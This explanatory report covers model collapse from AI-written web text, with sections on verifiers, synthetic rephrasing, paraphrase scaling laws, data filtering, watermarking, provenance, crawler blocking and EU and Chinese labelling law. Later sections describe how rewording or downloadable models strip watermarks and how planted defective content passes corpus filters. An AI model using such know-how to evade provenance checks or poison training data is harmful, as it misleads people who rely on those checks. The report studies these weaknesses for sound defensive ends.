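In their version of linear regression, the verifier has its own estimate of the right answer and accepts examples that are close enough to what that estimate predicts. Even a yes-or-no decision brings in information from outside the cycle. Without a verifier, all the information later models have about frogs comes from the first sample of frogs, and each round of copying can only degrade it. A verifier whose estimate comes from other frogs can push the models' estimate back towards the truth.

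Filtering model-written text with a verifier reduces random error but adds the verifier's own bias. Yi and colleagues proved that after many rounds the model converges to the verifier's estimate, wherever it started. A stricter verifier leads to the same estimate at a different speed.

Suppose the true mean length of a frog species is 24 millimetres and a verifier's estimate is 25. A model that starts at 28 will improve until it reaches 25, but a model that starts at 24.2 will get worse as it moves to 25. A verifier therefore helps in the long run only if it is closer to the truth than the model is, and training can't correct errors that the verifier shares.

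Yi and colleagues tested this on an image model trained on 500 pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, it produced digits about as clear as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Without the filter, its digits degenerated. Filtering helped because the verifier used for filtering contained more information about digits than the 500 pictures did.

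*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Qiao and colleagues showing that biased selection can speed up collapse. For instance, a filter that prefers typical-looking text would remove the unusual reports that sampling may already lose. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays an argument that languages with little text and marginalised communities may suffer collapse earlier and more severely, because they are already rare in the data. Reliable selection in a language such as Greenlandic would also require a verifier that knows the language.

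In terms of Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, a good verifier reduces both the synthetic share p and the mismatch c². This is easier for mathematics or code than for facts such as the length of a frog, because a computer can check a proof, but someone has to find a frog and measure it. The analysis assumes that such checks exist and does not address what they can be based on.

### Models that learn from one another

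Most of this theory covers one model and its successors, but real models also learn from competitors' output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such a system as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on its output. Some sources are stable, such as a supply of natural data or a model that no longer changes. A model is unstable if no path of arrows leads to it from a stable source.

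One result is that a model collapses if it is unstable or if it learns, directly or indirectly, from an unstable model. "Collapse" here means that, in the long run, the model's error becomes infinitely larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data.

If three models train only on one another, all three collapse. A fourth model that trains mostly on human text but takes a small, constant share of its data from one of the three also collapses. This happens even if 99% of its training data is human-written, because the errors in the model-written share keep growing. A model that trains entirely on the output of a stable model does not collapse, even though none of its training data is human-written.

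This shows that the outcome depends on where the rest of the text comes from and whether anything ties those sources to the world, as well as on the share written by humans. Stable results can still be inaccurate. A model that nobody updates will keep giving the same wrong length for a frog, and models trained on its text can learn that length without collapsing in this sense.

Closed loops like that of the three models are probably rare among today's large models, since nearly all of them train on a lot of human text. A closed loop is easier to imagine for a single topic, such as a rare frog. If models write all the new pages about the frog and the original description is no longer in any model's training data, models are in effect learning about it only from one another.

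### Which regime does the web resemble?

The web is much closer to accumulation than to replacement, because old pages remain available and people keep writing new ones. But the human-written share is falling.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed a very similar case. All old data stays, and each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the latest model, but the learner cannot tell which are which. For normal distributions, they found that the estimates approach the truth if and only if a certain sum grows without limit. Each batch adds to this sum the fraction of its samples that are real, multiplied by the batch's share of all accumulated data.

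If the batches are all the same size, the tth one makes up about 1/t of the data. With a constant real share of 1%, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the estimates eventually become exact. Even a real share that falls towards zero works if it falls slowly enough, for example in proportion to 1/log t. If it falls in proportion to 1/t, the sum stays finite and some error always remains.

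However, convergence can be slow. If less than half of each batch is model-written, the error in the mean falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. Above half, it falls more slowly. If 90% of each batch is model-written, the update rule implies that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much. Graphite's estimate that about half of new English articles are AI-written would put that part of the web near the threshold, though a bell curve is a very simple stand-in for the web. Turgeman and Tirer cite the slowdown as a reason to keep developing ways to identify generated data.

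The reassuring result also depends on the new real samples coming from the same distribution as the old ones. That is reasonable for the average length of frogs, if people keep measuring frogs. But if only one person ever reported a fact, new human writing about other things will not include it, so preserving the fact depends on whether the original document stays in the training data.

Keeping a document in an archive doesn't guarantee that later models will learn from it, because developers train on a selection. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case where data accumulates but each model trains on a random sample of it. Test error appeared to stabilise in experiments, although nobody had proved that it must. Suppose an archive starts with 10,000 documents, one of which describes the frog, and grows by 10,000 each generation, while each model trains on 10,000 documents chosen at random.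 When the archive holds 100,000 documents, any given model has a 10% chance of training on the description. If one model misses it, a later model can still learn from it because it stays in the archive. If each model's output replaced the archive instead, the description would no longer be there for later models to learn from.

Filtering can still cause model-written text to replace a little of the original text. For example, when the Olmo team's procedure removes near-copies, it may keep a later model-written page and drop the original.

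## What have experiments with real training corpora found?

The theory of model collapse rests mostly on equations and very small models. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo tested the effect of AI-written web pages more directly, using the public web corpus FineWeb. They identified AI-written documents with a detector from UncovAI, then trained one model with those documents and one without. The model trained without them did better, although it had less text to learn from. For comparison, they also trained a model on a version of FineWeb with some of the human text removed instead.

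This suggests that AI-written pages can make a corpus worse, not merely fail to improve it. But Barbaro and colleagues say only that such text "seems to deteriorate" the model, and the fact that AI wrote it may not be the whole reason. Many AI-written pages exist only to attract advertising, and removing human-written advertising copy might help just as much.

A stricter test would replace AI-written pages with human-written ones of the same kind, keeping the size and subject matter of the corpus the same. The labels for this already exist in WildAI, a data set described in *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Jenna Russell and colleagues labelled FineWeb documents by topic, format and authorship, using Pangram's commercial detector to identify authorship. A researcher could use these labels to replace a restaurant review written by a model with one written by a person.

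### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

When developers make synthetic data on purpose, they know which model wrote it and from what, so nobody has to rely on a detector. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, on as many as 200 billion tokens. Their natural text was unfiltered English text from Common Crawl. A small Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text:

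- **High-quality rephrasing.** Mistral rewrote a web page in clear, well-organised English, in the style of Wikipedia.
- **Question-and-answer rephrasing.** It turned the information on a page into a conversation.
- **Textbooks.** It wrote new chapters of about 450 tokens, often with exercises, from keywords and outlines drawn from Common Crawl.

Kang and colleagues trained models on each kind of synthetic text alone, on natural text alone, and on mixtures that were one third or two thirds synthetic. They compared the models by loss, the logarithm of perplexity. A lower loss means better prediction, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3.

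Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on natural web text. But at the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Raising the rephrased share to two thirds made little difference.

Synthetic textbooks did much worse, and models trained only on them had a notably higher loss than models trained on Common Crawl. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds stayed behind it. A two-thirds share did no harm with another kind of synthetic text, so the synthetic share of a corpus is a poor guide to its quality.

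The speed-up is large partly because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered Common Crawl, which contains a lot of badly written and badly formatted text that rephrasing cleans up. A developer who already filters web pages would presumably gain less. Synthetic text also looked less useful for larger models. When they extended their results to models of up to 200 billion parameters, with the amount of data fixed, models trained only on rephrased text fell behind those trained on Common Crawl.

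Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed. They saw no decline from rephrased text, but the textbook mixtures behaved roughly as collapse theory predicts. Each model learned from Mistral's output only once, so the experiment could not detect errors that build up over several generations.

### Where the content comes from

The difference between rephrasing and free generation matters for evidential grounding. If Mistral rephrases the biologist's description of her frog, the page it receives includes the figure of 24 millimetres, so it can pass the figure on even if its training data never mentioned the frog. If Mistral instead writes a textbook chapter from the keywords "frog" and "rainforest", every fact has to come from its parameters. If it never learned the length of this frog, it will leave the length out or guess.

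Rephrased text can therefore teach a new model things that the rephrasing model doesn't know. Freely generated text can explain and combine what the generating model has already learned, which may be useful, but it adds no new observations. Kang and colleagues mention a similar trade-off in Microsoft's Phi models, whose developers relied heavily on textbook-style data. The Phi team argues that such data particularly improves reasoning, but acknowledges that it may provide limited factual grounding and increase the risk of hallucination.

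Rephrasing isn't perfectly safe either. A model can copy 24 as 42, or drop the sentence with the measurement because it seems unimportant.

On the open web, one site owner might give a chatbot her own field notes and ask for a readable article, while another might enter only the word "frogs" and publish the output. A detector that relies on wording will flag both pages, so Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to distinguish them. They had a language model reduce each document to an outline of its content, then reworded the outline to remove traces of the original style. They trained a classifier on about 842,000 of these outlines, using Pangram's verdicts as the labels. Because the classifier never saw the original wording, it had to learn from the content.

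To test IdeaLens, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models prompts with increasing amounts of human planning. When the prompt contained only a topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the resulting documents as AI. When it contained the full outline of a human-written document, IdeaLens flagged 6.8%. The largest drop came when the prompts began to include each point's content as well as its role, such as "evaluation". Pangram's newest detector flagged 92.4% of the documents written from full human outlines, which is correct if the aim is to identify who chose the words.

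IdeaLens is less reliable in the opposite case. It flagged only 68% of 50 stories that 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote from outlines of AI-generated stories.

IdeaLens tended to classify a point as AI-like if it gave numbers or methods without the context a reader would need to check them, or claimed more than its evidence supported, and as human if it named a specific source that a reader could look up. The classifier learned these patterns without checking whether the points were true, and a model can invent a specific source. Still, the patterns suggest that freely generated pages often lack the details that connect a statement to its evidence.

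This complicates experiments like the one with FineWeb. A detector that removes every page with AI wording removes the readable version of the field notes along with the invented article. Pages with AI wording could be harmful on average even if those like the field notes are useful, and a developer who removed them all because of that average would lose some first-hand reports.

### How much is a paraphrased token worth?

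Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much a model gains from paraphrases of documents it already has. They started from a standard scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. They then added a term for derived tokens, which come from repeating or paraphrasing the original text:

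loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fresh tokens, and D′ is the number of derived tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments, except η (eta), which is the value of a derived token as a fraction of the value of a fresh one. A paraphrased token is as good as a fresh one if η is 1 and adds nothing if η is 0.

Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. They found that η falls as derived text accumulates, and wrote it as

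η = (R/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R))

where r is D′/D, the amount of derived text relative to fresh text. R is a ceiling. However many paraphrases a developer adds, they are never worth more than R times the original corpus. R itself depends on the size of the model and on how much fresh text it has:

R = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For paraphrasing, the fitted values are about e^30.5 for K, −1.52 for ρ and −1.30 for σ. Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as fresh text becomes more plentiful.

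Take a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, or 20 per parameter. The last formula gives R ≈ 0.72. If the developer adds 12 billion tokens of paraphrases, r is 1 and

η = 0.72 × (1 − e^(−1/0.72)) ≈ 0.54

The 12 billion tokens of paraphrases therefore count as about 6.5 billion fresh tokens. They lower the predicted loss from 2.71 to 2.59, while 12 billion fresh tokens would lower it to 2.53. Four times as many paraphrases, 48 billion tokens, would count as only 8.6 billion fresh tokens, and adding even more would barely raise that figure.

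The same formulas give very different results for models of other sizes. In this table, each model again has 20 fresh tokens per parameter. The last two columns give the ceiling R as a multiple of the original corpus.

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Value of a paraphrased token when D′ = D | Ceiling for paraphrasing | Ceiling for repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.6 billion | 0.99 | 35 | 14 |
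| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.54 | 0.72 | 4.0 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.5 |

For the smallest model, a paraphrase is almost as good as a new document. For the larger two, rereading the originals helps more than reading paraphrases of them. This is likely because a larger model learns more from a document the first time, so it has less to gain from a paraphrase. The row for 7 billion parameters extends the formula well beyond the models that Qin and colleagues trained, though the result is consistent with their conclusion that paraphrasing is ineffective at that size.

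This is much less encouraging than the result from Kang and colleagues, but the two experiments tested different things. Qin and colleagues paraphrased only filtered documents that were already in the model's training data. Kang and colleagues rephrased unfiltered pages, some of which the model may not have seen in the original. Qin and colleagues also used a smaller model to write the paraphrases, with 1.7 billion parameters compared with about 7 billion for Kang and colleagues, who found that going beyond roughly 8 billion did not reliably help.

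The method of rephrasing matters too. Datology AI says its BeyondWeb system, which rewrites selected web documents, substantially outperforms the best public training sets. The abstract of *BeyondWeb* says there is "no silver bullet" and that simple approaches may bring only modest improvements at great cost.

The scaling law is unsuitable for AI-written pages from the open web because Qin and colleagues expect η to lie between 0 and 1, so a derived token can be useless but never harmful. That is reasonable for a faithful paraphrase, but a page that wrongly gives the frog's length as 42 millimetres makes the model less accurate, so η for that fact should be negative. The FineWeb experiment also implies a negative η, if the model really did better without the AI-written pages.

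### Can a large enough model cope without filters?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power, a model can do better when trained on unfiltered web text, although developers have usually assumed that a web corpus needs heavy filtering. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the tokens, and the strictest, which removed duplicates and selected for quality, kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times.

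With little computation, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough computation, it beat all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions seemed likely to stay better however much computation was used. This is probably because the discarded pages still contain some information, which a large model can learn without being misled by the rest.

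Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of junk, random strings of made-up words and additional web pages with their words in random order. Both made small models worse, but the gap closed as models grew. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most of the shuffled mixtures than with the original sample alone. The words "France" and "Paris" still occur together after the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" is shuffled, and a model can learn from that.

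The effect held for samples of up to about 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers predict that training on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of training compute, that is enough to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on about 70 passes through the whole pool.

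However, the pool contains only pages that Common Crawl captured before 2023, so almost none of it came from chatbots. Unlike a shuffled page, which is easy to recognize and asserts nothing, a fluent page with the wrong frog length looks like every other page about frogs and contradicts the right one. Mohri and colleagues say that false content that looks just like high-quality text could do harm. They did not find large amounts of it in their pool, but a pool from 2026 might contain much more.

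Their result does show a drawback of strict filtering. A filter that keeps 2% of a corpus discards a lot of human writing, possibly including the only page about a rare animal.

Olmo 3's filters for spam, repetition and duplicates don't depend on who wrote a page, so a fluent, original-looking page written by a model can pass all of them. Some of the "fresh" tokens in Qin and colleagues' experiments were therefore probably AI-written. Like other developers, the Olmo team treats synthetic text it generated for a purpose very differently from text of unknown origin.

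### What the loss leaves out

Kang, Qin, Mohri and their colleagues all use loss as their main measure. Loss is a good measure of general ability but a poor measure of knowledge of rare facts, because it averages over every token in the test text, and most tokens are easy or common.

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a rare fact, such as the frog's length. One model gives the right token a probability of 50%, and a second, which has nearly lost the fact, gives it 1%. The second model's loss on that token is higher by ln 50, or about 3.9. Averaged over all 10,000 tokens, the increase is 0.0004, which is less than 0.02% of a total loss of 2.6. Qin and colleagues' formula is typically off by 2% or more, so a model could lose all its facts of this kind without visibly changing the loss curve.

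Kang and colleagues looked at individual tokens and found higher loss on some that were common in the test texts but rare or absent in the training data. No training set covered all of these tokens. Common Crawl had the widest coverage and most closely matched the test texts, but training on it did not give the lowest average loss.

The choice of test text also limits what these experiments can show. Kang and colleagues tested their models on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles from 2016, and on parts of the Pile, a collection from 2020. Both are too old to test whether a model has accurate information about events in 2025. Qin and colleagues used held-out documents from Dolma 3, which probably include some AI-written pages. One of the three test sets that Mohri and colleagues used, Cosmopedia, is entirely synthetic. When the test text is AI-written, a model gets credit for predicting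 what another model wrote, whether or not it is true.

Common benchmarks have similar limits. Mohri and colleagues also report results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. The knowledge these tests require appears on thousands of pages, so a model would lose it last.

A better test would start with facts that appear in only a few documents, including some from after 2022. Researchers would train identical models on corpora with and without AI-written pages, keeping the original documents in both. They would then ask about those facts and score wrong answers separately from "I don't know". If the AI-written pages only make the biologist's description a smaller share of the corpus, the model should more often fail to answer or give a typical length for a small frog. If the pages contradict her, it should more often answer 42. Giving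 her description more weight might solve the first problem, but the second also requires a way to tell which page is correct.

### Why have models kept improving?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that the AI-written share of web pages has risen to about 24%. Language models have become far more capable during that rise, so AI-written pages at this level have not stopped progress. This is good evidence against the strongest warnings.

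The improvement in models is weak evidence that AI-written web pages do no harm, because developers also used much more computing power, better training methods and carefully made synthetic data, any of which could hide a loss caused by those pages. The training data also lags behind the web, because a model released in 2026 learned from crawls of many earlier years, when a smaller share of pages was AI-written.

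The abilities that improved most may be the ones that depend least on new web pages, such as mathematics, where developers can train a model on generated problems. Any damage to factual knowledge would probably appear first in models' answers about recent, obscure subjects, such as a species discovered in 2025, because web crawls from before ChatGPT cannot cover them.

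## Can the origin of a text be established?

A developer who wants to keep the biologist's description of her frog and leave out the invented pages has to know where each page came from. Provenance, the documented origin and history of a text, could supply that information. But people want provenance to certify different things: that a person typed the text, that a person formed the claim in it, or that the claim is based on observation.

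Suppose a blogger asks a chatbot how long the frog is. The chatbot guesses 42 millimetres, and the blogger types its answer into a post by hand, though no person worked out the figure or measured a frog to get it. Now suppose the biologist gives a model her notebook, with caliper measurements of eleven frogs, and publishes the summary it writes. No person typed the summary, but the claim is hers and is based on her measurements.

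| Text | Did a person type it? | Did a person form the claim? | Does it rest on observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's guess, copied out by hand | Yes | No | No |
| A model's summary of the biologist's notebook | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hiker's own guess on a forum | Yes | Yes | No |
| A log that a program writes from a thermometer | No | No | Yes |

Evidential grounding depends only on the last column. Most available methods, including detectors that classify a text by its wording, are closer to answering the question about typing.

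### Text from before ChatGPT

The simplest way to avoid chatbot text is to use pages that an archive captured before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The date has to come from the archive, because the owner of a page can put any date on it.

*Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, lists the crawl dates of three public training corpora. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, so all of it is old enough to keep. RefinedWeb runs to February 2023 and Dolma to June 2023, so a developer would have to remove the last few months of each.

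A page dated before chatbots were widely used was probably not written by one, but its date is weak evidence that anyone checked it. Bots had already written much of the Cebuano Wikipedia by then, and in 2008 Dylan Breves added a made-up name for the coati, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia.

The amount of old text is also fixed. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times. Epoch AI expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 it had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It changed its forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections, and that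 models can be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance.

The limit looks less abrupt because Mohri and colleagues found that large models can also learn from pages that filters usually discard. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 2% of the stock of text that Epoch AI estimates is available, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that stock the largest companies have used.

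The more serious limit is that old text lacks later discoveries and corrections. A model trained only on such archives would avoid chatbot text, but its knowledge would become more outdated every year.

### Counting green words

A company can also mark text while its model is writing it. The best-known method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model chooses each token, a program applies a fixed rule to the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random, but anyone who has the rule can reproduce it. The program then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, so the model chooses them more often than it otherwise would. A reader is unlikely to notice, because both lists usually contain suitable words.

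To test a text, a detector works out the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. It doesn't need access to the model. In text by somebody who ignored the lists, the green share should be close to the share of the vocabulary that is green. The test measures how far the count exceeds this:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ (gamma) is the expected green share. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) still uses this test.

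Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each position, and 140 of the tokens turn out to be green. Chance alone would give about 100, so

z = (140 − 100) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200) = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

An unmarked text would reach this score by chance about once in 130 million tries. The evidence is much weaker for shorter texts. A 50-token text with the same 70% green share has a z-score of only 2.8, which an unmarked text would reach about once in 430 tries.

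These odds are correct only if each token is an independent trial. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) measured a higher rate of false alarms than the theory predicts. Repetition is one likely cause. If a phrase occurs ten times in a text, its words fall on the same lists each time, so the test counts one coincidence as ten.

False alarms become important when a developer tests a whole crawl. Even if the theoretical odds were exact, a cut-off of z = 4 would flag about one unmarked page in 32,000, or about 68,000 pages in a crawl of 2.14 billion unmarked pages.

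### Google's version

Google DeepMind announced a watermark for text from Gemini, Google's chatbot, in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). The company later published the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* and released the code. The watermark affects which word the model chooses when several are about equally likely, and the pattern of choices "acts as a key" for the detector, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explains.

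SynthID-Text makes this choice through a knockout tournament. In a simplified version, the model draws four candidate tokens according to its own probabilities. A secret key gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1 that looks random. The candidates meet in pairs, the higher score wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. The two winners then meet in a second round with new scores, and the winner of that round goes into the text. A detector with the key can recalculate the scores, which are higher on average in watermarked text than in other text.

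Because the candidates come from the model's own probabilities, the tournament can leave the overall mix of words unchanged. Nature Asia describes two modes, one that preserves quality and another that gives up a little of it for a stronger mark. Google DeepMind compared responses in about 20 million live Gemini chats and found no loss of quality in the first mode. The extra computation was negligible.

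Both kinds of watermark depend on the model having more than one plausible next word to choose from. After the words "The frog is 24", the next word is almost certain to be "millimetres", and no watermark can change that without spoiling the sentence. A list of measurements will therefore carry a weaker mark than an essay of the same length, which makes factual claims harder to trace.

### Paraphrase and models without a watermark

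Rewriting a text removes some of the watermark. Suppose someone changes every fourth word of the 200-token text. In the simplest version of the green-list scheme, each list depends on the token just before, so changing a word also changes the list for the next word. About half the tokens are then green only at the chance rate, so the expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to 120, and z falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

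In a longer text, the watermark can survive the same editing. If 60% of 800 tokens are green, z is back at 5.7. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* is therefore right that the mark weakens gradually. But if a model without a watermark rewords every sentence or translates the text, little of the watermark is left to detect. SynthID's scores also depend on the preceding words, so thorough rewriting damages its mark in the same way.

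Downloadable models are a bigger problem. The program that chooses the tokens also adds the watermark, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls that program and can leave the watermark out. So although a strong watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model chose the words, a missing one is hardly any evidence that a person did.

A watermark can identify a chatbot's answer even after someone types it out by hand, because the words stay the same. The blogger's post would therefore still carry the watermark, but so would the model's summary of the biologist's eleven measurements.

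### Why plain text loses its credentials

Signed content credentials record where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or program computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's content. It stores the hash with a record of which tool made the file and when, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the file afterwards, the hash will no longer match its content.

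A museum could sign a PDF of the biologist's description in this way, and a reader could then confirm that the figure of 24 millimetres came from the museum. The signature would not show that the figure was right, because it would be just as valid on a PDF that misprinted 24 as 42.

The credential is stored in the file alongside the text, so it isn't carried over when a reader copies a sentence from the PDF into a message. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a guide to complying with European law, states that "free-form text cannot transport metadata". It asks companies to sign text in formats such as PDF and Word, but not text in a chat window.

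Ordinary data preparation, like copying, separates a text from its credential, because it extracts only the page's main text. Developers could avoid this by checking the signature before extraction and storing the result with the text.

The European Commission's code also allows companies to log their models' output and check a text against the log when someone asks about it. This requires no mark in the text, but it works mainly for wording that has changed little, and each log covers only one company's models. Logging also means storing what chatbots wrote for people, so the code requires limited retention periods and does not accept logging as the only method.

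### What data sets record about themselves

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that includes Longpre and Mahari, examines how well AI developers document their data. In a 2023 audit of more than 1,800 text data sets, it found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence in over 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%. A later audit covered nearly 4,000 data sets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content came with a ban on commercial use, so the terms had been lost between the source and the data set.

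A text's licence is one of the easier details to record, since somebody usually wrote it down at the source. If data sets lose the licence, they are unlikely to preserve who measured a frog or whether a model rewrote the report.

### Sites that shut out crawlers

Provenance is also of little use to a developer who cannot collect the text. *Consent in Crisis* covers 14,000 web domains that supplied text to the training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Longpre and colleagues used Internet Archive copies to track each site's terms of service and robots.txt file month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. Site owners use robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid.

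In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose robots.txt completely blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7%. Among the domains that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, although most crawlers do not read them.

Site owners have continued to close their sites to AI crawlers since then. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites a count showing that more than one million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block these crawlers by July 2025. The count does not measure how much text those customers publish, so it cannot be used to update the 2024 percentages.

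Whether carefully written sources are the first to close to crawlers depends on the kind of source. News sites clearly were, with nearly 45% of the news tokens from the largest domains off limits by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. News organisations pay reporters to go and look at things, and no archive from before 2022 can replace their reports on later events. But forums and social media also drove the rise, and the writing there is much less careful. Longpre and colleagues do not list university or government sites among the main causes, so crawlers can probably still reach the biologist's page.

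Longpre and colleagues selected the largest domains by how much text they supply, so these domains are not necessarily the most careful. Still, the researchers expect crawls that respect robots.txt to contain less news and more text from shops and organisations. Pages on .com addresses contain far more AI-written text than pages on university addresses, so this shift could raise the AI-written share of a corpus even if nobody published another AI-written page.

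A robots.txt file has no legal force of its own, so it limits only the crawlers that obey it. Companies can also buy licences from publishers that block their crawlers. The rules may do more harm to public archives than to these companies. Sites covering 13.3% of the tokens from C4's largest domains block Common Crawl, and sites covering 3.2% block the Internet Archive. If neither archive can visit a page, nobody will later have an independent record of what it contained and when.

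### Legal duties to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to ensure its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation gave systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026 according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Text in circulation before August needs no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the law does not help identify AI-written pages already in the archives.

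The duty is mandatory, although following the code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. For text in a chat window, the code requires only a watermark, and only when the text is longer than 200 tokens, because current methods are too unreliable on shorter text. Signatories must also test whether their marks survive paraphrase and translation, as far as technically feasible.

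Signatories must offer a free way to detect their marks, but they may restrict the detector for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, since a weak result could mislead the public. The code lists regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers among these experts. The list does not include companies that want to clean a training corpus, although they would have the most pages to test. By February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, so that a person with a suspicious text does not have to try every company's tool.

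A separate rule requires publishers to tell readers when a model wrote a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission states in its code that these labels are not meant to indicate how trustworthy the content is.

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the July 2026 changes did not suspend the duties on such models. In the official template, developers list the largest web domains they crawled and give information about synthetic data. A summary with this little detail can show that a developer crawled a travel site, but not whether the model trained on the site's page about the frog.

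China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require providers to put visible labels on many kinds of generated content, including chatbot text, and to record its origin in the file's metadata. Online platforms must look for this metadata and label the content that carries it. A person who copies only the words can leave both the label and the metadata behind. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers to explain the source, size and type of their training data to regulators who ask, but not to the public.

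### Filters that judge the form

If a page has no record of its origin, a developer has to judge it by its content. Common quality filters do not do this well. Some opponents of AI deliberately feed crawlers material that looks normal but contains mistakes. In November 2026, *Anti-AI in the Wild* reported how the filters behind several public corpora handled such material.

Three people checked 322 documents sampled from one of these services and found a defect, such as an invented fact or faulty logic, in 68% of them. The filters for computer code accepted 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. Filtering reduced the proportion of defective documents only from 66.5% to 65.2%.

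One corpus's filters rejected nearly all of the planted prose, while another's accepted about half. The strict filters reacted to the format of the documents rather than their mistakes, and also rejected genuine technical documentation. Programs trained to recognise good writing did no better, and some rated the planted text above real web pages.

The researchers did not train a model on the planted material, so they could not measure how much harm it would do. There is also very little of it compared with the ordinary AI-written text on the web. The weakness matters mainly because an honest mistake can look as normal as the planted material.

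*Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends checking whether the content is correct or where it came from. Language models are not yet reliable at checking correctness. When the researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers, the models agreed with the humans much less than the humans agreed with each other.

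## When texts copy one another, what can still teach a model what is true?

A developer who cannot tell where a page's claims came from can still count how many other pages agree with it. Next-word training does this automatically. Suppose that 700 web pages give the frog's length as 24 millimetres and 300 give 42. A model predicts these pages best if it gives "24" a probability of 70% and "42" a probability of 30%, and a chatbot that picks the likelier number will answer 24. If another 1,000 pages with 42 appear before the next crawl, the best probabilities become 35% for "24" and 65% for "42". The chatbot will then answer 42, even though the frog's actual length has not changed.

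Treating repetition as evidence works well when people make mistakes independently. If a thousand people copy the biologist's figure of 24 by hand and one in ten gets it wrong, some will write 42, 34 or 2.4, but about 900 will still write 24. The most common figure is then almost certainly the one she published. But if someone makes a mistake early and 900 others copy it, the most common figure will be wrong.

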